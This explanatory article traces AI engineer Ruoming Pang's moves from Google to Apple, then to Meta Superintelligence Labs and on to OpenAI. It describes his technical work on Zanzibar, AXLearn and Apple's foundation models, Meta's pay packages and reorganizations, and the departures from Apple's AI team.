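# Ruoming Pang's move from Meta Superintelligence Labs to OpenAI in February 2026

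## The companies, the jobs and the pay terms

Ruoming Pang is an AI researcher and engineer who left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, about seven months after joining Meta from Apple. The technology news site The Information first reported the move on 25 February, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. It added that OpenAI had tried to recruit him for several months and that he had left Meta the week before. Pardesi (2026) relayed the report for Reuters in *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta, The Information reports*. Reuters got no immediate reply from either company. Pardesi also cited Bloomberg's report that Meta had hired Pang on a pay package worth more than $200 million over several years.

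AI has a different role in each of the three businesses. Apple sells devices and uses its models to run features on them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells access to its models. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Ads brought in $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report that US law requires of listed companies. Meta made $18.3 billion in profit that quarter, which it could spend on AI. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, argued that OpenAI and some others have made superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, their central mission, while Meta mainly wants better products that hold people's attention and so sell more ads. Mike Proulx, a Forrester analyst whom she interviewed, disagreed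 and thought Meta just wanted the best models.

### Foundation models and the trouble with Llama 4

At Apple, Pang led the team that built the company's foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on very broad data and then adapts to many products. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and often of images and sound, from a vast quantity of data. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors slightly. In the next stage, post-training, engineers use chosen examples and scored attempts to train the model to follow instructions, answer questions or write code.

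All this is expensive, so a company wants to use one model in as many products as it can. Meta did this with its Llama models, which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users by mid-2025. But a weak foundation model makes every product that depends on it worse.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it fell short of expectations and that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Meta kept postponing the largest version, Behemoth. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba already had one. Some of the main Llama researchers had left for competitors.

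Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centers that year, compared with $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. Judging by what he did next, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the company lacked the right people more than hardware. He tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the AI search company Perplexity. Both turned him down, but he had more success hiring individuals.

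On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo, which Fortune printed in full, that he was putting Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). It would combine the existing model, product and research teams with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, previously chief executive of the startup Scale AI, would lead the division as Meta's chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would partner with him and run products and applied research.

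The memo contains no complaint about Llama 4. Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about versions 4.1 and 4.2. But he also wrote that the new lab's research was meant to "get to the frontier in the next year or so", which concedes that Meta was not there yet. (The language models that Meta released in April 2026 had a new name, Muse.)

Zuckerberg listed eleven researchers who had just joined Meta or were about to. By his descriptions, seven had come from OpenAI. Pang was not on the list, but Zuckerberg promised more arrivals in the coming weeks, and Pang's move to Meta became public a week later.

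### What Meta bought from Scale AI

Wang's hiring came with the largest payment. Scale AI sells labeled data, examples that people sort, annotate and correct so that AI companies can train their models on them. On 12 June 2025, Scale announced that Meta was investing in it and that Wang was leaving for Meta.

Press reports gave different prices for Meta's stake in Scale AI. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) first reported a $10 billion plan on 8 June, and its editors raised the figure to about $14 billion three days later, citing CNBC. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cited unnamed sources who put the price at around $15 billion in cash. Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, sources say* (2025) cited two other unnamed people, who gave $14.3 billion for 49% of the company.

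The last pair of numbers, $14.3 billion for 49%, is the best supported. A Scale spokesperson confirmed both numbers and that the stake carries no votes, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. If 49% costs $14.3 billion, the company is worth $29.2 billion, which is close to the $29 billion Scale gave as its new value. A price of $15 billion would imply $30.6 billion, so the Axios figure looks rounded.

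Meta's filing supports the smaller figure but doesn't confirm it. In a note to its accounts, Meta described the purchase as a non-voting minority stake and recorded $13.79 billion of the total price as an equity investment. Meta didn't state the total or the percentage it bought in the note, or explain what the remaining roughly half a billion dollars paid for.

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI's shares, and the more common mistake is to say that it acquired the company. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025), for instance, first calls the deal an acquisition and only later mentions the 49%. Meta cannot vote its shares and told investors that it has no significant influence over how Scale operates. According to The Decoder, CNBC reported that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full takeover. Wang kept his seat on Scale's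 board, and Jason Droege, the company's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

Fortune (2025) nonetheless called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning the purchase of a company for its staff. That description is partly fair, since Wang's move was part of the deal. But the $14.3 billion should not be added to what Meta pays its researchers, because Meta got shares for the money, and those shares may keep or lose their value whatever Wang does.

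### The four groups of August 2025

Seven weeks after founding MSL, Meta rearranged it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Restructures AI Group Again in Pursuit of Superintelligence* (2025) dates the change to a memo that Wang sent on 19 August. He split the division into four groups:

- TBD Lab trains Meta's large language models. Wang leads it himself and described it in the memo as "a small team". The letters stand for "to be determined", as ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* explains, and the placeholder stuck.
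- FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) is the research lab that Meta, then still Facebook, set up in 2013. Robert Fergus runs it. Wang wanted its ideas to feed into TBD Lab's larger training runs.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns models into things that Meta's users can use, such as the assistant and its voice features.
- MSL Infra builds the computing systems on which the other groups depend.

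Wang also dissolved an older group, AGI Foundations, and spread its staff over the new ones. Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven from OpenAI, became chief scientist. By Goldman's account the leaders of the groups all report to Wang, including Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had introduced in June as Wang's partner. In the same month Meta paused hiring across MSL except for roles it considered critical. A Meta spokesperson called the pause and the new structure "mundane", the ordinary planning of a company that had just taken on a lot of people. (Meta later cut jobs in the division and reorganized it again.)

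MSL and TBD Lab are easy to confuse because journalists have called both "the superintelligence team". MSL has thousands of employees, most of whom already worked at Meta when Zuckerberg renamed their part of the company. TBD Lab is the small group he spent heavily to recruit. A departure from MSL may therefore be ordinary turnover at a large company, and Field found in August 2025 that several of the exits then in the news did not involve TBD Lab.

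### What an infrastructure team does

Pardesi wrote that Pang oversaw "artificial intelligence infrastructure" for MSL at Meta. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that Aparna Ramani was to run MSL Infra under the August plan. It is unclear how the two roles fitted together. The reports are six months apart, and the responsibilities may have shifted in between.

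A large model is too big for any single chip to train, so engineers spread the job over thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Their software has to divide the model and the data among the chips and keep the chips exchanging results without long waits. Some chips always fail in a cluster that size, and when one does, the software has to restart the work from a saved copy. Once the model is finished, other software has to run it for users quickly and at a tolerable cost. In his memo, Wang gave MSL Infra the GPU clusters, the data systems, the developer tools and what he called "environments", which are practice settings, such as a simulated coding project, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

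This work is less visible than inventing a new kind of model, but a company might pay a fortune for it mostly because small improvements are worth a lot when applied to so much hardware. If a cluster costs $10 billion and better software gets 5% more useful work out of it, the company gains roughly what another $500 million of hardware would have given it. At the end of June 2025, Meta had servers and network equipment on its books that had cost $85.8 billion, for all its businesses and not only AI, and it was buying more. This calculation doesn't show how much of an improvement any one person brings, which is harder to estimate.

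### How the pay works

Meta's offers to engineers in mid-2025 were worth many millions of dollars a year, well above what Apple paid for similar work, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2025) republished. Journalists usually report such an offer as a single figure, the pay package, which is the total of several kinds of payment over several years.

Salary is the fixed amount an employee earns each month. A signing bonus is a one-time payment for joining. Employees who leave early, typically within a year or two, often have to repay some or all of it.

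A stock award is a promise of shares that the company delivers in instalments. Its reported value normally reflects the share price around the time of the offer, so the award can turn out to be worth much more or much less. Meta awards restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share when the employee has met the conditions. Employees owe income tax at that point, so Meta withholds some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. In the first half of 2025 Meta issued 31 million shares, withheld 13 million and paid $9 billion in tax. Even an employee who stays to the end therefore takes home a good deal less than the reported value. Employees can sell Meta shares on the stock exchange, but shares in a private company, as OpenAI was when Pang joined it, may have no buyer until the company arranges a sale.

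Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares become the employee's own, for example in equal parts over four years. Some contracts have a cliff, which is an initial period, often a year, during which no shares vest. All the shares for that period vest when it ends. A milestone condition makes part of the pay depend on a target as well as on time, such as a certain share price or the release of a product by a certain date.

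In a hypothetical example combining these terms, an engineer gets a salary of $500,000, a signing bonus of $1 million and $8 million in shares that vest monthly over four years after a one-year cliff. A further $2 million in shares depends on a milestone in the fourth year. A newspaper would call this a $13 million package, but she receives the full amount only if she stays four years and the milestone is met. If she resigns after eleven months, she has earned about $460,000 in salary and no shares, and she may have to return the bonus. If she resigns after thirteen months and keeps the bonus, she leaves with about $3.7 million before tax, assuming a steady share price.

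Much of the talk about MSL confused signing bonuses with pay packages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was in a good position to hear about the offers because Meta was making them to his staff, but he was not a neutral source. Goldman instead wrote of packages above $100 million, "typically spread out over several years". Field cited reports of as much as $300 million over four years, a number that Meta disputes. A recruit with a $100 million signing bonus would have most of the money early on, subject to any duty to repay it. If the $100 million were instead a package paid mostly in shares with a one-year cliff, a recruit who left in the eleventh month would get very little of it.

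## What Pang built at Google and Apple

The public evidence of Pang's abilities comes mostly from technical papers he wrote with colleagues. Nearly all of them concern software for very large computing systems, and his skill with such software is probably why Apple, then Meta and then OpenAI hired him.

Pang has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a master's from the University of Southern California and a PhD from Princeton, according to Business Today (2026). He worked at Google from July 2006 to August 2021, ending as a principal software engineer, and then moved to Apple. Those dates come from The Org's short career profile, *Ruoming Pang*. Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* that by July 2025 Pang was a distinguished engineer at Apple and managed its foundation models team.

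### Zanzibar

Google's Zanzibar system checks whether a person is allowed to open a shared file in Drive or a private video on YouTube. It does the same for Calendar, Photos and hundreds of other services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) described the system at a conference of USENIX, an association for computer systems research. Pang is the first of the paper's 14 authors.

Zanzibar stores each permission as a short record that links an object, a relation and a user. The record `doc:budget#viewer@10`, for example, makes user number 10 a viewer of the budget document. A record can also give access to a whole group, and groups can contain other groups. To check whether Ann may read the budget, Zanzibar looks for a record that gives her user number access. It also searches the groups that have access, and any groups nested inside them, until it finds her or has no groups left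 to check. Services can add general rules, such as that anyone who may edit a document may also view it, so they don't have to store a second record for every editor.

The hard part is timing. Google keeps copies of all the permissions in more than 30 places around the world so that most checks can use a nearby copy, but that copy may be a few seconds out of date. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy, he can read the new documents. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

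Zanzibar could prevent this by always using the latest data, but then each check would have to wait for distant data centers to synchronize. Instead, it uses a token called a "zookie". When Charlie saves a document, Zanzibar issues a token that encodes the current time, and Drive stores the token with the document. Later checks on the document include the token, and Zanzibar may answer them from any copy of the permissions that is at least as recent as the token. Bob was removed before the token was issued, so every such copy reflects his removal. This requires timestamps that are in the right order even for changes made on different continents. Zanzibar gets them from Spanner, a database that other Google engineers had already built.

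Most documents are far older than a few seconds, so a nearby copy is nearly always recent enough. Checks with a token more than ten seconds old outnumbered the others by about a hundred to one.

By the time of the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion records and handled over 10 million requests a second on more than 10,000 servers. Speed matters because a single search in Drive may need hundreds of checks before it can show results. In a sample week in December 2018, half of ordinary checks finished within about 3 milliseconds and 95% within about 11, even at the worst moments. The paper's abstract gives a slightly better figure for three years of use, with 95% finishing in under 10 milliseconds. Over those three years, Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter.

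Much of the engineering went into rare cases. If a document suddenly becomes popular, thousands of identical checks may reach one machine, so Zanzibar processes one and makes the others wait for the result. If the database is slow to respond, Zanzibar sends the same request to a second copy and takes whichever answer arrives first. This benefits 1% of database reads, or 200,000 reads a second.

Pang's experience with Zanzibar probably applies to training large models. Zanzibar isn't an AI system, but it poses much the same problem of coordinating thousands of unreliable machines.

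### Lingvo and speech recognition

Pang also worked on speech recognition at Google, and on Lingvo, a software framework that engineers there called Babelfish. Lingvo is a library of reusable parts for building and training models that turn one sequence into another, such as sound into text or English into German.

KrASIA's *Trapped by silence* reports that Pang co-led Lingvo with Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, and that more than 1,000 projects inside Google adopted it. The 2019 Lingvo paper doesn't establish who led the project. The references in *SequenceLayers* (2025) list all 91 of its authors, with Wu third, Chen fourth and Pang twenty-first.

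Some of his influence shows only in the acknowledgments of other people's papers. *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021), which builds on Lingvo, thanks him and two others for "helpful discussions and technical guidance". It also cites two speech papers he co-wrote, one of them on improving recognition in unusual cases. *Controlling Computation versus Quality for Neural Sequence Models* (2020) cites another paper he co-wrote, on translating speech or text before the sentence is finished.

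Of the papers Pang co-wrote at Google, the one on GSPMD was the most important for his later work. GSPMD is a method by which a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip, automatically splits a large model across many chips. Pang is eleventh of the paper's 16 authors. GSPMD became a foundation of the training software he worked on at Apple.

### AXLearn

Apple began developing that software, AXLearn, in late 2021, within months of Pang's arrival. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software grew from a handful of users to hundreds of developers, with more than 10,000 experiments under development at any time. Mark Lee and Chang Lan are the paper's first authors, and four others are "core authors". Pang is the corresponding author, who is the contact for questions about the paper and often a senior member of the project.

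Apple wanted its engineers to be able to try new model designs with little extra code. In much training software, the code for each part of a model has to include details of the parts inside it, so a small change to an inner part requires changes to every part that contains it.

One such change is to turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. An ordinary model sends every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, through the same block of calculations in each layer. A mixture of experts has many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few, so the model can be much larger without much more computation per token. In DeepSpeed, another training framework, making this change to a single model took over 200 lines of code, not counting the code for the experts.

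AXLearn keeps the settings of each part separate and arranges them in a tree. A script of about ten lines can replace every ordinary block in the tree with a mixture of experts. The surrounding parts stay the same because both kinds of block take and return data in the same form. Apple used the same script in more than 1,000 experiments.

Lee and colleagues measure this advantage by how the number of changed lines grows with the size of the code. If a company has N modules and wants to add M variants of a feature, most rival frameworks need changes in proportion to N times M. AXLearn needs the same number however large N and M become. They also estimated the cost for a company with 20 versions of its model. The estimates cover the mixture of experts and rotary position embedding, a common way to encode where each token stands in a text:

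| Framework | Rotary position embedding: lines changed | Mixture of experts: lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 400 | 20 |
| DeepSpeed | 320 | 4,000 |
| TorchTitan | 240 | 400 |
| Flax | 600 | no public example |
| Praxis | 300 | 5 |
| MaxText | 200 | 300 |
| AXLearn | 0 | 0 |

The zeros cover only changes to existing modules, not the ten-line script. The other numbers are estimates for an imaginary company, based on the rivals' public code, because Apple keeps the size of its own collection secret. They also vary a lot by feature. Adding a mixture of experts to Praxis or Megatron-LM already takes few lines of code, so AXLearn would save little there, whereas rotary position embedding needs at least 200 lines in every rival.

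Apple also didn't want to depend on one chip supplier, so AXLearn runs on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers describe a model once, and a compiler called XLA translates it for each kind of chip. The compiler alone doesn't give the best speed, so engineers also write "mesh rules", which set how to divide the model, which intermediate results to keep in memory and how precisely to do the arithmetic on each type of chip. For attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, AXLearn switches to code that specialists have tuned by hand for that chip.

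How much this flexibility reduces performance depends on the chip. In a test with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, AXLearn used 68.0% of the theoretical capacity of Google's TPUs, compared with 64.4% for Google's own MaxText. On 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs, it reached 40.0%, compared with 47.2% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Lee and colleagues call this "a trade-off we are willing to take". On Amazon's chips, AXLearn reached 25.0%, with no other system for comparison.

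They also followed one hardware failure during a training run on 32,768 TPUs. It set the run back 21 minutes, or about 11,500 hours of chip time. Spare machines took over within 4 minutes, reloading the last saved copy took another 9, and the system spent the rest repeating lost training.

### Apple's foundation models

Apple used AXLearn to train the models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for everyday tasks such as summarizing notifications and rewriting text. Apple introduced the models on 10 June 2024. One has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs on the phone. A larger one runs on Apple's servers.

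*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes how Apple made its small language model. Engineers trained a model with 6.4 billion parameters and removed the less useful parts. They then trained the rest to imitate the predictions of a larger model, a technique called distillation. Distillation raised the score by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and by about 3% on a test of school mathematics.

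At the usual 16 bits per weight, the small model would take about 5.5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone that also runs other apps. Apple therefore made large groups of weights share a table of 16 values, so the phone stores only a 4-bit table position for each weight. Some layers used 2 bits per weight instead, which lowered the average to 3.7 bits and the model's size to about 1.3 gigabytes.

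Compression makes a model somewhat worse. Apple recovered most of the lost quality with adapters, small sets of extra weights that it trained on about 0.15% as much data as the model itself. Each feature then got its own adapter, typically tens of megabytes, which the phone loads when needed. The summarizing feature needed further correction because the small model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a message instead of summarizing it.

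Apple had people compare answers to 1,393 prompts. They preferred Apple's small model to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on 47.7% of prompts, preferred Phi-3-mini on 28.1%, and rated the rest as ties. They preferred Apple's server model to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on just over half. OpenAI already had a better model by then, GPT-4, but Apple's server model beat it on a benchmark for calling software tools.

Apple (2025) described the next generation of models in *Tech Report 2025*. Apple's announcement page is dated 17 July 2025, ten days after the news of Pang's departure, so most of the work must have taken place under him. The new small model needs less working memory. As a model generates text, it stores results for all the earlier text in a key-value cache. In Apple's design, the last 37.5% of the layers reuse results from earlier layers instead of storing their own. This makes the cache 37.5% smaller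 and shortens the wait for the first word by about as much.

Apple also compressed most of the small model's weights to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values for each. To limit the loss of quality, it simulated the rounding during training so the model could adapt. The weights then fit in about three quarters of a gigabyte. Apple compressed the server model to 3.56 bits per weight, using a format from computer graphics because its chips already have circuits that unpack it with almost no overhead.

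*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, disputes that the small model uses a uniform 2-bit scheme and describes shared tables of values instead. That description fits the 2024 model. Apple clearly states that the 2025 model uses 2 bits per weight, although the scheme isn't quite uniform because the table that represents the vocabulary uses 4.

The 2-bit version scores 64.4 on MMLU, down from 67.8. This matters for Apple's comparison with its rivals, in which the uncompressed model narrowly beats Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, at 66.4. The version that fits on a phone scores lower than that. (Qwen would presumably lose points from compression too, so this doesn't show that Alibaba's model is better.)

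Apple gave its 2025 server model a new structure, dividing it into parallel "tracks" that exchange results only once every few layers. Engineers usually split a large model so that its chips have to exchange results twice in every layer, and waiting for these exchanges wastes time. Exchanging results only every fourth layer eliminates 87.5% of the exchanges. Apple trained the model with AXLearn on 8,192 TPUs.

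Some of the savings were in training. A new system for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses scored attempts, matched an older one with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less computing time. For distillation, Apple expanded the small model into a mixture of 64 experts and used that as the teacher, which cut the cost of training a teacher by 90%. Apple cites a 2024 paper for the mixture's design. Pang is the last of its eight authors, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

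However, Apple was behind on test scores. Its server model got 80.2 on MMLU, compared with 85.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84.9 for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model of similar size. Scout also did better on the two other tests Apple reported, although Apple says human graders tended to prefer its own model's text. The best model from Pang's team scored below one of the Llama 4 models that had just disappointed people, so Meta is more likely to have hired him for his experience of training and running models efficiently than for benchmark results.

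### What is hard to replace

Other companies can copy these designs without hiring Pang. Google published Zanzibar's design, and the open-source project OpenFGA has since built its own version, as OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* explains. Apple has released AXLearn's code for anyone to use.

Published designs contain much less about what went wrong. Lee and colleagues mention some of it. They started in PyTorch, the most common AI framework, and switched to Google's tools after GSPMD appeared, betting that chipmakers would improve their compilers. They also found that rented data centers fail in obscure ways, such as hardware corrupting data without reporting an error, and that fixing these failures took close work with Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Someone who has dealt with such problems can recognize them sooner, but few people have this experience because few organizations own or rent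 tens of thousands of chips.

A mistake that wastes a week on 8,192 chips loses about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Pang's $200 million package would pay for about 70 such weeks. To justify it, he would have to prevent mistakes on much larger clusters or also make everyday work faster.

It is hard to say how much of the work was Pang's own. He managed Apple's foundation models team, and his place as first author of the Zanzibar paper suggests he played a leading part in that project. IQ.wiki's *Ruoming Pang* calls him Zanzibar's sole technical lead from 2012 to 2017, but a wiki is weak evidence, and the paper's acknowledgments name many other engineers. He is the fourth author of the 2024 Apple report. The 2025 report lists hundreds of contributors "in random order", so his position in it doesn't show how much he contributed. Even a more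 informative list would not settle the question, because a manager's most valuable decisions may be whom to hire and which projects to stop, and technical papers rarely cover those.

Zhifeng Chen, also at Apple, had a record very similar to Pang's. He co-wrote the papers on Zanzibar, Lingvo and GSPMD and contributed to Apple's 2025 models. He was to take over the team, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg poaches top Apple AI exec for Meta’s 'superintelligence' team*. But Pang's deputy, Tom Gunter, the first author of the 2024 report and a core author of AXLearn, had left the month before Pang did. A team can probably replace one such person from within, but not several in quick succession.

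## Apple to Meta, July 2025

On 7 July 2025, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Pang was leaving Apple for Meta, citing unnamed people who knew of the move. They said Meta had offered him tens of millions of dollars a year. Meta declined to comment, and Apple and Pang didn't immediately respond. Other unnamed people told Gurman that Meta had hired two more researchers that day, Yuanzhi Li from OpenAI and Anton Bakhtin, who had worked on the Claude models at Anthropic.

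Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report but got no immediate answer from Apple or Meta, according to The Daily Star's *Apple's top AI executive Ruoming Pang leaves for Meta, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Shibu (2025) wrote later that week, in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, that Meta had confirmed the hire on Monday. Meta presumably confirmed it after Bloomberg and Reuters had asked.

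On Wednesday 9 July, Gurman and Riley Griffin reported in Bloomberg that Pang's whole package was worth more than $200 million over several years. According to TipRanks's summary of the report, the sum was in line with Meta's offers to its other major AI recruits, and Apple hadn't tried to match it.

The two figures are consistent, since $200 million over four years, for example, would be $50 million a year, which is "tens of millions". Both figures come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Shibu cites Meta only for the news of the hire. Most of the package was stock with conditions attached, so Pang could end up with much less.

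### Pang's team and the delayed Siri

Apple had hired Pang from Google in 2021 to develop its large language models. According to The Information, as summarized by AppleInsider, Apple let him work from New York instead of moving to its headquarters in Cupertino, California, and he expanded an initially small group by recruiting from other tech companies. The Information also reported that Apple formally made him the group's head in 2023 and that the group had 40 researchers by 2024. Gurman put the group at roughly 100 people in mid-2025, and most of the engineers reported directly to Pang.

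iPhone owners used the team's models for fairly small conveniences, such as summaries of emails and web articles, custom emoji called Genmoji, and Priority Notifications, which picks out urgent alerts. In June 2025 Apple announced that outside developers could build the models into their own apps.

In June 2024 Apple showed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on the user's personal data, respond to what was on the screen and control apps more precisely. It planned to release these features in early 2025. According to The Information, Pang's team believed at the start of that year that a language model for an all-new Siri could be ready by April. The team demonstrated a version that could hold a conversation and complete tasks, and John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, called it the "future of the company".

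In March Apple postponed the new Siri to 2026. People who talked to The Information said Apple hadn't consulted Pang's team or told the team what was wrong. AppleInsider warns that such people may have motives of their own.

Apple then moved responsibility for Siri from Giannandrea to Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, and Mike Rockwell, who had developed the Vision Pro headset. Pang's team stayed under Giannandrea, so the executives who needed a model for Siri did not manage the people building one and could look for one elsewhere.

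At the end of June, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple Eyes Major Shift to Siri to Revitalize Its AI Efforts* that Rockwell had immediately told his new group to compare Apple's models with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. After several rounds of tests, Rockwell and other executives judged Claude the most promising. Apple asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on Apple's own servers, so that users' data would stay under its control.

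The talks with Anthropic stalled because Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with steep annual increases. Apple hadn't made a final decision, and work continued on "LLM Siri", the version that used Pang's models.

This upset the foundation models team. Managers had assured its members that the March reorganization was about Siri, not their models. Now some felt that Apple was blaming them for its slow progress in AI, and they told colleagues that they could leave for the multimillion-dollar packages Meta and OpenAI were offering.

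Earlier in 2025, the team also disagreed with Federighi about whether to release several of its models as open-source software. A release would have shown the team's progress and let outside researchers help improve the models. 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t* relays The Information's report that Federighi refused in an email to Pang, writing that researchers already had plenty of open models from other companies. Two people who knew of the matter said he was more worried that the public would conclude Apple had made too many compromises to fit its models on iPhones.

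The Information reported that performance fell "dramatically" when Apple shrank the models. Apple's technical report from that July suggests a smaller drop. The small model lost 3.4 points on MMLU, though that is only one test.

### Why Apple didn't match the offer

According to Shibu, Bloomberg's explanation was that the offer far exceeded what Apple normally pays even its top executives. Tim Cook, then chief executive, received $74.6 million in 2024, including $58.1 million in stock. Everyone else at Apple earned well below Meta's offer, according to MacRumors' *Meta Offered Apple AI Executive Over $200 Million to Leave*.

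Pang's figure covers several years and Cook's covers one, so they can't be compared directly. If Meta's package ran for four years, Pang's annual pay would be about two thirds of Cook's. To match that, Apple would still have had to pay him far more than his manager, Daphne Luong, or her manager, Giannandrea.

Apple would also have found it hard to raise only one person's pay. Gurman reported in June that Apple often paid its AI engineers half or less of what they could get elsewhere, while Meta was offering some engineers between $10 million and $40 million a year. Paying everyone on a team of 100 $10 million each would cost $1 billion a year.

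Apple could have afforded that. Its iPhone sales exceeded $85 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone, and Anthropic was asking for more than $1 billion a year just to supply a model. The more likely obstacle is that engineers elsewhere in the company would have wanted similar raises. Higher pay also would not have given Rockwell a better model for Siri in time.

Apple did compete for staff when it thought it could. In June 2025 the engineers behind MLX, its open-source software for developing AI models on Apple chips, threatened to leave. Apple made counteroffers, and they stayed for the time being. After Pang left, Apple told the remaining members of his team that it was "reevaluating" their pay, according to The Information.

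### Who else left

Zhifeng Chen took over the team, as Apple had planned. He added a layer of managers between himself and the engineers, and people close to the team named four likely candidates for those jobs. One of the four, Zirui Wang, left for Google DeepMind within seven months.

Tom Gunter, Pang's deputy, had already left Apple in late June after about eight years. He worked briefly at another AI company and then followed Pang to Meta. Mark Lee, Pang's first major hire at Apple, also followed him there. Both moves were public by 18 July, according to The Decoder's *Meta is luring more top AI researchers from Apple with million-dollar deals* (2025).

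More exits followed over the next months. Apple World Today's *The exodus from Apple’s artificial intelligence team continues* counted seven people from Apple's AI groups who had gone to Meta, including Jian Zhang, the lead AI researcher for robotics. Three members of the foundation models team chose OpenAI or Anthropic instead. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported four more exits from the team, in an article reprinted as The Star's *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures* (2026). Together these reports name ten people who left the team from June 2025 to January 2026:

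| Next employer | Former members of the foundation models team |
|---|---|
| Meta | Ruoming Pang, Tom Gunter, Mark Lee, Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang |
| OpenAI | John Peebles, Nan Du |
| Google DeepMind | Zirui Wang |
| Anthropic | Zhao Meng |
| A new company | Yinfei Yang |

The seniority of those who left is a bigger concern than their number, because Apple lost the team's head, his deputy, his first major hire and one of the candidates to manage it under Chen. Losing ten of roughly 100 people in about seven months would not be alarming at most technology companies, though the true number is probably higher, since journalists mostly hear about prominent people. Two others on Apple World Today's list, Bowen Zhang and Yun Zhu, may also have belonged to the team.

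Apple also lost AI leaders outside the team. Ke Yang went to Meta in October 2025, weeks after Apple had put him in charge of an effort to let Siri answer questions from the web, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025). Stuart Bowers, one of the most senior executives working on Siri, left for Google DeepMind a few months later.

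AppleInsider argued that the press had exaggerated all this. Its writer began counting the Apple employees named on the company's research papers and reached nearly 200 after four of 96 pages. He or she also pointed out that many of the senior people who left had been at Apple for six years or more, and considered this normal turnover. The count is good evidence that Apple hadn't run out of AI researchers, but it covers research across the whole company, so it is weak evidence about a team of 100. Gunter's eight years at Apple fit the pattern of long tenure, but Pang had been there for only four.

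Pang's exit probably encouraged some of the others, particularly Lee, who followed him within two weeks. But it can't explain Gunter's decision to leave Apple, which came first. In July 2025 several engineers were already telling colleagues that they planned to go to Meta or elsewhere. MacRumors' *Apple Loses Another Key AI Leader to Meta's Superintelligence Labs* (2025) reports that Apple lost around a dozen AI staff to rivals between January and late August, so some had left well before him. The Star attributes many of the later exits to Apple's decision to use outside technology.

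### Apple's turn to Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. In a joint statement (Google, 2026), they said that Apple would base its next foundation models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, and that these models would help run a more personal Siri later that year. Apple said it had chosen Google after "careful evaluation" because Google's technology was the most capable.

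Anthropic, the favorite in June 2025, had not been chosen. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to supply the models because it wanted to develop its own devices.

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device. One has 3 billion parameters, like its predecessors, and the other has 20 billion, normally far too many for a phone's working memory. Apple therefore keeps the full larger model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads only the parts needed for each request.

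Apple's model selects a set of experts when it first processes a request and re-evaluates the selection only from time to time. An ordinary mixture of experts may use different experts for every token, and flash storage is too slow for that. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at once. Apple researchers developed the underlying technique.

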